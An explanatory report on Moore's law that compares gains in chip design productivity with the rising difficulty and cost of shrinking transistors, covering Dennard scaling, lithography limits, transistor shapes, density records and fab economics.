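# Moore's law and chip design productivity: whether better design tools offset the rising difficulty of shrinking transistors

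## What Moore's law says and what it means for productivity to keep pace

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It held roughly for half a century, but chipmakers needed a growing amount of research and engineering to keep it going. The people who do that work use computers, which get better with each doubling. Whether these tools have improved faster than the work has become harder depends on what one counts.

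A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. In the common type, current flows through a short channel of silicon between two contacts, and the voltage on a nearby electrode turns the current on or off. A few transistors wired together form a gate, which is a small logic circuit. One kind of gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Industry figures usually count four transistors as one gate. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon on which a factory has formed transistors, today often billions of them, and the wiring that connects them. The factory prints the patterns one layer at a time by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating.

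A process node is one generation of this manufacturing technology, such as "5 nm" or "2 nm" (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre). The number used to be the size of a chip's smallest feature, which was 130 nm across on a 130 nm chip, according to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026). Engineers later found other ways to pack circuits more tightly, such as building transistors upwards, but marketers kept lowering the number. On a "5 nm" chip, neighbouring transistors are 48 nm apart and the finest wires are 36 nm apart, according to industry figures in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. The roadmap of Imec, a Belgian research centre, reaches "0.3 nm" by 2038, according to Shilov's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (2026). If that were an actual measurement, it would be the width of one or two silicon atoms.

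### What Moore predicted

Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker, when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He argued that putting more components on the same piece of silicon, in the same package, makes each one cheaper, until so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. The number of components per chip that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with the manufacturing cost per component down to a tenth of its 1965 level, and 65,000 by 1975. He had very little data to support this projection. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes a line through five data points.

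Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke this growth down into its sources in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become some 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised density about 32-fold, which together account for a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called device and circuit cleverness, mostly the removal of wasted space between components. The best memory chips were already so tightly packed that he expected at most another factor of four from this source, so he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

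Carver Mead of Caltech gave the law its name. Moore attributed the often repeated figure of 18 months to Dave House, a colleague at Intel, who reasoned that computer *performance* would double in that time because transistors were becoming faster as well as more numerous.

### Five quantities under one name

The Chip Letter recalls that in September 2022 the head of Nvidia called Moore's law dead and the head of Intel called it alive and well. People can disagree so completely partly because "Moore's law" refers to several quantities that used to rise or fall together but no longer do.

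Moore's law today usually refers to the number of transistors per chip, without Moore's condition that the chip be the one with the lowest cost per component. Doubling every two years means growing 41% a year. Economists often write 35%, which is the same rate continuously compounded. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) uses the 35% figure. It sometimes refers to chip density, but the series it plots is transistors per processor.

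Transistor density, the number per unit of area, is a narrower measure than transistor count, since a chip can also gain transistors by getting bigger. When engineers cut every length by 30%, each transistor takes up about half its former area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so density doubles. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*, a blog essay, estimates the smallest possible transistor footprint at each node from the spacing of transistors and wires. On that measure, density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002, kept rising reasonably well for more than a decade after that, and has clearly levelled off by the "2 nm" node. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* compared its models with chips on the market and found an earlier slowdown, with density falling short of doubling per node since 2008. Both findings can be right, because real layouts do not reach the smallest possible footprint.

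Cost per transistor was closest to Moore's own concern. It fell because density rose much faster than the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon. In the early decades it fell by 20–30% a year, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. Kressel, writing for the OECD, notes that one transistor sold for a dollar in 1960 and that a chip with a billion of them now costs under three dollars. But cost per transistor falls only while density rises faster than the cost of processing each unit of area. TechInsights' *Moore's Law broken?* gives an example in which inflation of 4% a year adds 8.2% to costs over two years while density rises only 7%, so each transistor becomes more expensive even before any new manufacturing step adds to the cost. The Stanford review shows cost per transistor levelling off from about 2012, though its chart relies on a presentation from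 one company, Qualcomm, and stops around 2016. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, goes further, concluding that processing costs per unit of area now rise faster than density, which by his definition ends the law regardless of the transistor count.

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster. Then heat became a limit, and processor clock rates stopped rising, in about 2007 according to the blog The Shape of Code.

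Computing per dollar is what most buyers care about, and it depends on all of the above as well as on software and on how designers arrange the transistors. It can therefore improve less than a newer node would suggest, or improve without one. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) reports a finding by Davies and Sankaralingam that moving from 12 nm to 3 nm speeds up transformers, the type of program behind today's language models, by at most 2.9 times, where three doublings would have suggested eight. They also found that specialised designs at 12 nm could beat general-purpose ones at 7 nm by a factor of 2.5 when running a trained model.

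### Two kinds of work

Making a new chip involves two separate jobs, process development and chip design. Process development is the research and engineering that makes a new node manufacturable. In *Are We Really Ready for VLSI²?* (1979), a talk about chips with very many transistors, Moore wrote that it must deliver a sequence of processing steps, rules for laying out circuits, and an electrical description of the components. Chip design starts from these and turns a specification for one product into the patterns that the factory prints. Companies that own factories do the process development, along with the suppliers of their machines. The main one is TSMC of Taiwan, which made about 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024, and Samsung is another. Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and Broadcom design chips and own no factories. Intel is one of the few companies that do both jobs. Process engineers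 are constrained by physical limits, while designers face too many possible arrangements for any program to search for the best one.

Each job has its own measure of productivity. For chip design, the standard definition comes from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which was the industry's joint forecast of technical needs until the mid-2010s. ITRS's *Design* (2011) defines designer productivity as the number of gates an average engineer can fully design in a year. This covers every step from specification to printable pattern, although one can also measure the early and late steps separately.

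Bloom and colleagues define the productivity of research on shrinking transistors as the growth rate achieved divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate this number by dividing the research spending of chipmakers and equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that a pay rise does not count as extra research.

Design productivity is output per person, while research productivity is a percentage growth rate per person. Suppose 100 researchers take chips from one million transistors to two million in two years, and a later group of 100 takes them from one billion to two billion in the same time. Research productivity has not changed, even though the later group added a thousand times as many transistors. A fall in research productivity therefore means that the same percentage gain takes more researchers, not that each achieves less in absolute terms. Bloom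 and colleagues make this point when they suggest "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" as a more accurate title for their paper. Design productivity can thus rise every year while research productivity falls.

### The effort accounting

For chip design, one division does most of the work:

engineer-years = design complexity ÷ output per engineer-year

Lattin (1979), in *VLSI Design Methodology*, divided transistor count by designer productivity to warn his fellow engineers how long layout would take. At an optimistic ten transistors per layout designer per day, he calculated, a 1982 microprocessor with well over 100,000 transistors would take more than 60 person-years just to lay out. The roadmap's cost model also divides complexity by productivity, then multiplies the result by the cost of an engineer-year to get labour cost.

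If complexity grows at rate *c* a year and productivity at rate *p*, effort is multiplied by (1 + *c*) ÷ (1 + *p*) each year, so for small rates it grows at about *c* − *p*. In an invented case where complexity grows 40% a year and productivity 30%, effort grows 7.7% a year (1.40 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.077) and doubles in a little over nine years. Over twenty years, each engineer's output rises 190-fold, but complexity rises more than 800-fold, so a team of 100 has to grow to about 440. If pay also rises 5% a year, the long-run rate in the roadmap's model, the cost of designing a chip grows about 13% a year and doubles in under six years.

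A chip's measured complexity depends on whether copied transistors are counted. Lattin noted that Intel's 8086 processor had 29,000 transistors, of which designers had drawn only 6,600; the rest were copies. He thought that more regular layouts could cut the 60 person-years for the 1982 chip to five. Such copying appears as a large productivity gain if every transistor is counted, but as a simpler chip if only the drawn ones are. Effort is complexity divided by productivity, so either count gives the same effort if it is used for both.

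Companies also don't have to use all the transistors available. ITRS's *Design* (2001) described a design productivity gap, in which the number of available transistors grows faster than engineers' ability to design with them meaningfully. Companies can fill the gap with more engineers, but *Design* also predicted designs with "less valuable content". Moore had already shown in 1979 that few of Intel's recent products came close to the complexity its factories could manage. A steady team size is therefore weak evidence that tools have kept up, because the team may have settled for an easier chip.

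### Three tests of keeping pace

A strict test for chip design is constant effort per chip. Each new generation must take no more engineer-years than the last, so productivity must grow as fast as complexity. The roadmap's 2011 edition sets a slightly higher requirement, that productivity more than double each generation, to stop design cost from growing exponentially. An exact doubling would not be enough because engineers' pay also rises. With two-year generations and pay rising 5% a year, productivity has to grow about 2.2-fold per generation.

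A company's finance department would more likely ask whether design cost stays constant as a share of revenue. In the invented case above, design cost rises 13% a year. If sales rise 15% a year, the company passes this test, but its teams keep growing, so it fails the test of constant effort. Passing the revenue test shows that customers are willing to pay for the extra engineers, but it is weak evidence about the engineers' tools.

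If each doubling of density takes the same effort, research productivity in process development is holding steady. Design software could improve enormously without affecting the result of this test, unless it also helped the people who develop the process.

Moore's 1979 talk gives an example of a field that passed one test and failed another. The person-months needed to define, design and lay out a complex chip were doubling every two and two-thirds years, so designers were failing to hold effort constant. With the cost of a person-month rising 10% a year, design cost per chip doubled every two years. But Moore expected the number of components to double every two years too, so design cost per component would stay flat. By that more forgiving measure, designers were keeping pace. Moore was not reassured, because the cost of manufacturing a chip hardly depended on its complexity, and design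 was therefore becoming the larger expense. He concluded that chip suppliers would need very large markets to spread the design cost over. Whether they passed the revenue test would depend on how many chips they could sell.

Rising output per designer is not enough to show that better computers will design still better ones and so bring ever faster growth. Bloom and colleagues point out that if research productivity had stayed constant, the 18-fold rise in research effort since 1971 should have made the growth rate behind Moore's law 18 times higher. In their data, that rate hardly changed. The data already include any feedback from better computers, so over those decades the feedback was not strong enough to make the doublings come faster.

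## How transistors are made smaller and why each step has become harder

For about thirty years, engineers could improve a transistor by making the same design smaller. The smaller version switched faster and used less power, so research on finer printing brought several benefits at once. Since the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors has brought fewer of these benefits, and it has often also required a new material, a new transistor shape or a new kind of light for printing.

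### The rules for a perfect shrink

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM worked out what has to change when a transistor shrinks in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). They divided the voltages and every length by the same factor, including vertical lengths such as the thickness of the insulator beneath the control electrode. They also raised the concentration of the impurity atoms that engineers add to silicon to control how it conducts. Because voltage and distance fall together, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the device behaves like a small copy of the old one.

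Suppose engineers multiply all lengths and voltages by 0.7.

| Quantity | Calculation | After the shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Current | falls with voltage | 0.7 |
| Capacitance (charge needed per volt) | area ÷ insulator thickness = 0.49 ÷ 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Switching delay | capacitance × voltage ÷ current | 0.7 |
| Power per transistor | voltage × current | 0.49 |
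| Power per unit of area | 0.49 ÷ 0.49 | 1 |

A chip of the same size then holds twice as many transistors and runs about 40% faster without giving off more heat. The IBM group tested the rules with a much larger step, a factor of five, which thinned the insulator from 100 nm to 20 nm. The small transistor behaved electrically like the large one on a scale five times smaller, except that charge moved about 10% less easily through the more heavily treated silicon.

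The scaling rules in the 1974 paper had two exceptions, wires and leakage current. A wire that shrinks by a factor of 0.7 in every direction has half the cross-section but 70% of the length, so its resistance rises by 43%. Signals take as long as before to travel along it, while the transistors at either end get faster. Leakage current is the small current that flows through a transistor when it is off. The paper presented this leakage as a concern mainly for memory chips, but three decades later it stopped voltage from scaling in processors too.

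### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage. Below the threshold, the current falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on temperature and hardly at all on the transistor's size. At high operating temperature, lowering the threshold by about 100 millivolts increases leakage tenfold (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006, *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*). If a transistor has a threshold of 0.4 volts, another shrink by the scaling rules lowers it to 0.28 volts and raises leakage about 16-fold. The next shrink lowers it to about 0.2 volts and multiplies leakage by another seven, on a chip that now has four times as many transistors.

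The threshold voltage can therefore be lowered only so far. This also limits how far the supply voltage can fall, because a transistor switches slowly when the two are close together. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that processors ran on 5 volts until the mid-1990s. The supply voltage then fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, until the 130 nm generation, after which it fell slowly if at all. Dennard and his co-authors reported that by the 90 nm generation, lowering both voltages further would have raised the total power of fast chips at a given speed.

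Electrons also leaked through the insulator. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives about seven atoms as the thickness below which this leakage becomes significant. In 2007 chipmakers turned to hafnium-based insulators, which can be thicker for the same electrical effect. That dealt with the leakage through the insulator, but the threshold problem remained.

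If engineers keep shrinking transistors at a constant voltage and still raise the speed, the power per transistor no longer falls. Twice as many transistors in the same area then give off twice the heat. Dennard and colleagues projected a fourfold rise in power density over two generations. Chipmakers avoided this rise mostly by not raising clock rates further.

The rules had never held exactly. Horowitz and his co-authors found that power density had risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s, mainly because designers raised clock rates faster than transistors sped up. But designers could count on the next node to bring a power-hungry design back within its power limits. Once it no longer did, some of the difficulty of shrinking moved from process development to chip design, and designers had to save power themselves by switching off idle circuits, spreading work over several slower processors and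 building specialised hardware.

### Printing finer lines

None of this stopped factories from printing smaller patterns. The limit there comes from optics:

smallest half-pitch = *k*₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else, including the mask design, the angle of the illumination and the quality of the light-sensitive coating. Engineers have lowered *k*₁ over the years, but it cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure of regular lines.

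| Light | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at *k*₁ = 0.25 | Half-pitch at *k*₁ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet, with water under the lens ("immersion") | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 43 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 12 nm |
| High-aperture ("High NA") EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 7 nm |

The wires on a "5 nm" chip repeat every 36 nm, a half-pitch of 18 nm. Immersion lithography cannot print wires this close together in one exposure, even with a perfect process, but EUV lithography can.

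Chipmakers began using EUV machines in volume production only around 2019, years later than the industry had planned. In the meantime they used multiple patterning, which builds one fine pattern out of several coarse ones. The simplest version splits the pattern between two masks. The factory prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. The second exposure has to be aligned to within a few nanometres, or the lines will be unevenly spaced.

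Another version avoids that alignment problem. The factory prints temporary lines at twice the final pitch and covers them with a thin film. It etches the film away everywhere except on the side walls of the lines, then removes the lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, which serve as the mask for etching the layer below. Doing this twice gives four lines for each one printed. The method produces only long parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into useful pieces, and designers must use layouts built from straight segments. A layer that once needed a single exposure now needs a sequence of depositing, etching, cleaning and measuring, and any of these steps can introduce defects.

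EUV reduced many of these sequences to a single exposure, but air and glass absorb its light, so the whole machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Depth of focus falls with the square of the numerical aperture, so raising the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 leaves about a third of the depth. The wafer must therefore be flatter and the coating thinner. The higher-aperture optics also print only half the usual area at a time, so a large chip needs two exposures joined at a seam.

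Chipmakers disagree about whether they need these machines yet. Intel uses high-aperture EUV in volume production for some layers of its Panther Lake processors, according to Evertiq's *Intel Foundry and ASML report High NA EUV production milestone* (2026). Intel and ASML, which makes the machines, are working on both the seam and a larger mask that would remove it. TSMC does not plan to use the machines for any node through 2029. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) quotes Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, calling the technology "very, very expensive". TSMC also has the densest transistors of the three leading makers, so access to these machines is clearly not what limits density today.

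### Reshaping the transistor

In a conventional flat transistor, the control electrode lies on top of the channel. When the channel is long, the electrode controls whether current flows. In a very short channel, the electric field of the contact at the far end reaches under the electrode and helps pull current through even when the transistor should be off. This leakage is worst deep in the silicon, furthest from the electrode.

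The FinFET, which Intel introduced at its 22 nm node around 2011, solves this by standing the channel upright as a thin fin. The electrode wraps over the top and both sides, so no part of the channel is far from it. Current also flows along the tall sides of the fin, so the transistor can carry more current without taking more area on the chip.

Fins also have limits, because the control electrode does not cover their lower edge and designers can increase the current only by adding whole fins. The latest design replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each surrounded on all four sides by the electrode. Engineers call the electrode a gate, so this design is known as gate-all-around. These gates are different from the logic gates counted in productivity figures. To build the sheets, a factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches out the silicon-germanium,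 and fills the narrow spaces with insulator and metal. Designers can vary the width of the sheets to trade speed against power. Martins and Kobylinska explain in *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* that TSMC, Samsung and Intel all use the design in their latest generations, each under its own brand name.

Each new shape restored the electrode's control over a shorter channel, but leakage still depends on temperature in both, so supply voltages have fallen only a little since the flat transistor's last years.

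### Wires and power from the back

The wiring problem that Dennard's group described has become worse than their calculations suggested. Copper needs a lining to stop its atoms from drifting into the surrounding insulator, and the lining does not shrink as fast as the wire. A wire 18 nm wide with 2 nm of lining on each side has room for 14 nm of copper. If the wire shrinks to 0.7 times its original width and the lining stays the same, the copper is under 9 nm wide, nearly 40% narrower than before. Electrons also scatter off the surfaces of a narrow wire and the boundaries between its copper grains, which raises the resistance further. A growing share of a circuit's delay therefore comes from its wires, and faster transistors do not reduce that delay. Applied Materials, a maker of chip-factory equipment, sells a ruthenium-cobalt lining about a third thinner than its predecessors, which the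 company says lowers resistance by up to 25%.

These wires also carry power. Factories have traditionally put all the wiring on top of the transistors, so power lines and signal lines compete for space. Long, narrow power lines lose voltage, and transistors that receive less voltage switch more slowly. To fix this, factories move the power lines to the back of the wafer. They grind the silicon down to a few hundred nanometres or less and connect the transistors from below. This leaves the front free for signal lines and gives power a shorter path through thicker metal.

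Intel already does this in its 18A node. TSMC will follow with A16, which Tom's Hardware reports is 7–10% denser than the otherwise similar N2P. TSMC says the process will be ready in 2026 but expects volume production in 2027.

The change also requires connections from the back to line up with the transistors to within 10 nm, or about 3 nm in the most direct version. Thick silicon used to spread heat sideways, and Imec found in simulations that parts of a processor could run up to 14°C hotter without it. Like earlier manufacturing improvements, the change gives designers more work. Martins and Kobylinska conclude that designers can no longer check timing, power and heat one after another, since each now affects the others.

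### Memory cells and mismatched transistors

Much of a modern processor is fast memory called SRAM, which stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. The cell measured 0.021 square micrometres in TSMC's "5 nm" node of 2020 and stayed that size in one of its main "3 nm" nodes. For A14, due in 2028, TSMC reports a cell below 0.017 square micrometres, according to 凤凰网's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's conference paper. That is a reduction of about a fifth in eight years, whereas halving every two years would have shrunk the cell to a sixteenth of its 2020 area.

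The main obstacle is random variation between small transistors. A small channel contains few impurity atoms, so one more or fewer makes a noticeable difference, and slightly ragged edges matter more in a smaller device. As a rule of thumb, the random spread in threshold voltage is inversely proportional to the square root of the transistor's area, so halving the area widens the spread by about 40%. A memory cell works by balancing its transistors against each other, and a chip has hundreds of millions of cells, so even extremely unlikely mismatches occur in some of them. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues already called memory cells unacceptably unstable at low voltage because of such variation. Gate-all-around transistors need few impurities in the channel, which reduces variation, but stress from the new connections on the back of the chip adds another source of it.

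Variation wastes power in the rest of the chip too. A designer has to assume that the slowest transistors limit the chip's speed and the leakiest ones determine its power. Horowitz and colleagues note that the average leakage is higher than the leakage of an average transistor, because leakage rises exponentially as the threshold voltage falls, so the few leakiest transistors dominate the total. Dennard's 2006 paper estimated that a chip without such tolerances could do the same work at the same speed with half the energy.

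Memory that hardly shrinks also limits how much denser a whole chip can become. TSMC calculates its "chip density" for a mixture of 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analog circuits. If engineers doubled the density of the logic but could not shrink the memory or analog circuits, the chip would still need 75% of its former area, so its density would rise by only a third.

### The density record

*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) gives the longest consistent series on density. It divides transistor count by chip area for the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, using chips from Fairchild and then Intel. Density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that. Transistor counts rose faster, doubling every 14 months and then every 25, because chips were also getting larger.

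A steady exponential fits these data poorly. The points deviate from the line in long runs, and all those since 1999 lie above it. Burg and Ausubel got a better fit with six S-shaped waves. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold within about six years, then hardly changed for at least three. They suggest that each wave began with a new technology, such as the silicon control electrode around 1971 or printing with deep ultraviolet lasers in the 1990s.

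The evidence for the pauses is weaker than the evidence that an exponential fits poorly. The series has at most one data point a year and comes from two companies, so a plateau may only reflect when Intel chose to replace a product. The procedure for finding the waves also searched for flat stretches and favoured them. On a statistical score that penalises complicated models, a model with two long waves beats the exponential by 14 points, but a six-wave model beats the two-wave model by only 6. The paper's links between waves and technologies are suggestions made after the waves were found. Still, the series gives good reason to distrust any forecast, optimistic or pessimistic, that extends a smooth line from a few recent years.

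Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip areas in 2014, so the record since then relies on outside estimates and manufacturers' announcements. Martins and Kobylinska report TechInsights' estimates for the densest logic in the current generation: about 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's N2, 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's SF2. These estimates depend on which circuits one assumes, so small differences mean little, but TSMC's lead of about 30% is too large to dismiss.

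TSMC's announced gains show the pace of shrinking most clearly. The doubling times below are calculated from each announced gain and the approximate time between the two nodes.

| Step | Start of volume production | Announced density gain | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3E to N2 | late 2023 to late 2025 | 1.15× (mixed chip) | about 10 years |
| N2 to A14 | late 2025 to 2028 | 1.20× (mixed chip), 1.23× (logic) | about 8 to 11 years |
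| A14 to A13 | 2028 to 2029 | 1.06× (logic) | about 12 years |

TSMC describes A14 as a full new generation and A13 as a small refinement of it, yet density rises at much the same yearly rate with both. Another refinement, N2U, adds only 2–3% to the logic density of N2P, according to TSMC (2026). A doubling every ten years is less than a third of the pace that Burg and Ausubel measured for the decades after 1973. The announced figures come from TSMC's own test circuits, and real products may not achieve them in full.

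Intel's next node, 14A, has reached version 0.9 of its design kit, the set of rules and models that designers work from (Killian, 2026, *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9*). TSMC's A14 reached the same stage in the same month (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*). Samsung has postponed its own "1.4 nm" process from 2027 to 2029.

These gains are much smaller than the node names imply. The "A" in A14 stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A14 nominally means 1.4 nm. If N2 and A14 described real lengths, lengths would shrink by 30% between them and density would double, but TSMC announces a density gain of 23%. From A14 to A13, the number in the name falls by 7%, but lengths shrink by 3%. According to Martins and Kobylinska, node names lost all connection to real dimensions at the 22 and 28 nm generation, about when FinFETs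 arrived.

### How many doublings are left

The main argument that transistor density is nearing its limit is that transistors now shrink very little sideways. Neighbouring transistors are 48 nm apart on a "5 nm" chip and still 42 nm apart in Samsung's latest experimental devices, according to the VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026). The factory has to fit a channel, two contacts and the insulation between them into that distance, and each stops working properly if it gets much thinner.

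Burg and Ausubel also expect density to level off, after one or possibly two more waves. Their sixth wave ended at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre, so two more tenfold waves would bring density to about a billion. N2's densest logic, at 313 million, would already be well into the second of these, at about a third of the final density. This comparison is rough because a whole chip is less dense than its densest logic, and they call the projection "a speculative leap". They also cite calculations that put the fundamental limits of physics many orders of magnitude beyond current manufacturing. In their view, engineering difficulty and cost would end the growth long before physics did.

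Those who expect many more doublings mostly expect them to come from stacking transistors. Logic circuits use transistors in complementary pairs, which now sit side by side. Samsung and Intel have both built experimental pairs with one transistor on top of the other, and SemiWiki reports that TSMC has made early circuits of this kind. Imec is working on channels made of materials only a few atoms thick, which should leak less current when they are very short. Its latest devices have contacts 50 nm apart, so they are not yet denser than silicon ones.

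Stacking has already worked for flash memory, which stores files in phones. Flash makers turned to it when they could hardly shrink their cells any further sideways, and density kept rising. Kioxia and Sandisk have joined two arrays of 218 layers each, and describe the method as a step towards more than 1,000 layers.

The main dispute is whether processors can be stacked in many tiers, as flash memory is. A flash factory can etch one deep hole through many layers and form a memory cell at each, but logic transistors need precise patterns and wiring on every tier. Logic transistors also switch constantly, while few flash cells are active at any moment, and the heat from every tier has to leave through the same area. Since voltage no longer falls much, doubling the tiers comes close to doubling the heat. Each doubling of the transistor count through stacking also requires twice as many tiers,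 so five doublings from a single tier would take 32.

Transistor counts can keep rising after density stops, because manufacturers can put more silicon into one product. TSMC plans a package for 2028 with about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. Whether this continues Moore's law depends on whether one counts transistors per package or per piece of silicon.

SemiAnalysis' *interconnects beyond copper* admits that Moore's law sometimes feels like "Moore's Wall", then points to the industry's long history of proving doubters wrong. That history deserves some weight, since FinFETs and EUV both looked doubtful for years before they worked. But Dennard's group identified the leakage problem in 1974, and although chipmakers have found other things to improve, no later invention has brought back the steady fall in voltage.

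The evidence better supports the slower forecast for the next few years. None of the nodes TSMC has announced through 2029 uses stacked transistors, and their stated gains are far below a doubling every two years. The 2030s are much less certain. Stacked pairs could bring close to one doubling within a generation or two. But each extra tier needs its own processing, so a denser chip would not necessarily have cheaper transistors.

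## What a new generation of chip manufacturing costs

A chipmaker starts paying for a new node years before it sells any chips made on it. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a node such as A14, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. The chipmaker pays first for research, then for the factory and its machines, and finally for the materials, power and labour that go into each wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes hundreds of chips at once. Chipmakers publish company-wide totals but not the cost of a single node, so almost every figure for one node is an outsider's estimate.

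### Research

Hutcheson (2025), in *The R&D Crisis redux*, estimates that the cost of the research needed to bring a node to its first tape-out, when a customer hands over a finished design, has grown by close to 30% per node. If that trend continues, the "7 ångström" node, three generations after 2 nm, would cost just under $10 billion. Even if the industry slows the growth, he expects the cost to exceed $8 billion. Working backwards from $10 billion at 30% per node gives about $4.5 billion for 2 nm.

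TSMC's accounts allow a rough check. The company spent NT$246 billion (about $7.9 billion) on research and development in 2025, 21% more than in 2024. That covered work on 2 nm, A16, A14 and later nodes, as well as packaging and older technologies. A node that costs $4–6 billion over several years would fit within that budget. But TSMC does not divide the total by node, so its accounts are not detailed enough to confirm the 30%.

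TSMC's revenue rose 32%, even faster than its research spending, so research fell from 7.1% of revenue to 6.5%. Revenue is therefore keeping up with research spending, at least in a boom year. But the growth in research spending per node understates how much more expensive progress has become, because each node now brings a smaller improvement. If a node adds 20% to density, the company has to pay for nearly four rounds of research to double it.

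### The factory

The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated that a 2 nm plant able to start about 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion, compared with $20 billion for a 3 nm plant of the same capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. IBS made this estimate before 2 nm production began, and attributed the increase to the larger number of EUV machines. Each machine costs about $220 million, and the high-aperture version about $380 million, according to the consultancy Simon-Kucher.

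Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, puts the cost of the same capacity at $28–30 billion for 2 nm and A16, up from $16 billion at 5 nm. He also attributes the increase to gate-all-around transistors and power lines on the back of the wafer, which have made much of the older equipment obsolete for the newest nodes. At the last major transition, chipmakers could reuse 60–70% of their equipment.

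The closest check on the IBS figure from TSMC itself is its July 2026 announcement of another $100 billion for Arizona. Wei said this would pay for "probably additional four or more" plants, or $25 billion or less each. TSMC did not give the plants' capacity, and some will package chips instead of making wafers, so the announcement shows only that the IBS figure is of the right order of magnitude.

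A plant that starts 50,000 wafers a month processes three million in five years. Recovering the investment over that time adds about $9,300 to the cost of each wafer for a $28 billion plant and about $6,700 for a $20 billion plant. On these estimates, moving from 3 nm to 2 nm costs an extra $2,700 per wafer in buildings and machines. These amounts assume the plant runs at full capacity, and they double if it runs at half.

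### Why so few manufacturers are left

Research and factories are largely fixed costs, which a company pays however many wafers it sells. Suppose that developing a node costs $5 billion. A company that sells three million wafers can recover this by adding about $1,700 to the price of each. A rival that sells a tenth as many has to add nearly $17,000. If the rival charges that much, it loses customers and has even fewer wafers to spread the cost over, but if it charges less, it loses money. Each increase in fixed costs therefore raises the number of wafers a company must sell to compete.

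Simon-Kucher counts a dozen manufacturers at the leading edge in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. About 20 years ago, when chip sales were growing about 6% a year and research spending 12%, Hutcheson calculated that research and engineering would take up 40% of sales by 2020. He credits collaboration and consolidation with preventing this. When companies merge or drop out, the industry pays for fewer parallel versions of the same research, but the number of companies left limits how much more it can save this way. Hutcheson sees very little room for further consolidation, which leaves collaboration and government subsidy as ways to manage the cost.

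TSMC took about 73% of the revenue from making chips to other companies' designs in early 2026, Samsung about 7% and China's SMIC about 5%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in 董's Chinese news report, *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*. Samsung's contract chipmaking business has lost money since 2022, according to the same report. TSMC puts its own 2025 share at 40%, but of a wider market that includes packaging, testing and companies such as Intel that make their own chips.

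Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer, hopes to enter the 2 nm market by charging less, according to Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices*. A low price may not be enough, because according to Wei, a customer first needs about five years to learn a process, try it out on test chips and prepare production with the manufacturer.

### What a wafer sells for

TSMC does not publish its prices. IBS put the price of a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000 and expected $30,000 for 2 nm, while a competing projection had 2 nm at $25,000. In August 2026, with 2 nm in production, 董 gave $30,000 as the starting price, so the higher estimate seems to have been about right. But the same report puts this only 10–20% above the price of 3 nm, which implies that 3 nm wafers have risen to $25,000–27,000, narrowing the gap.

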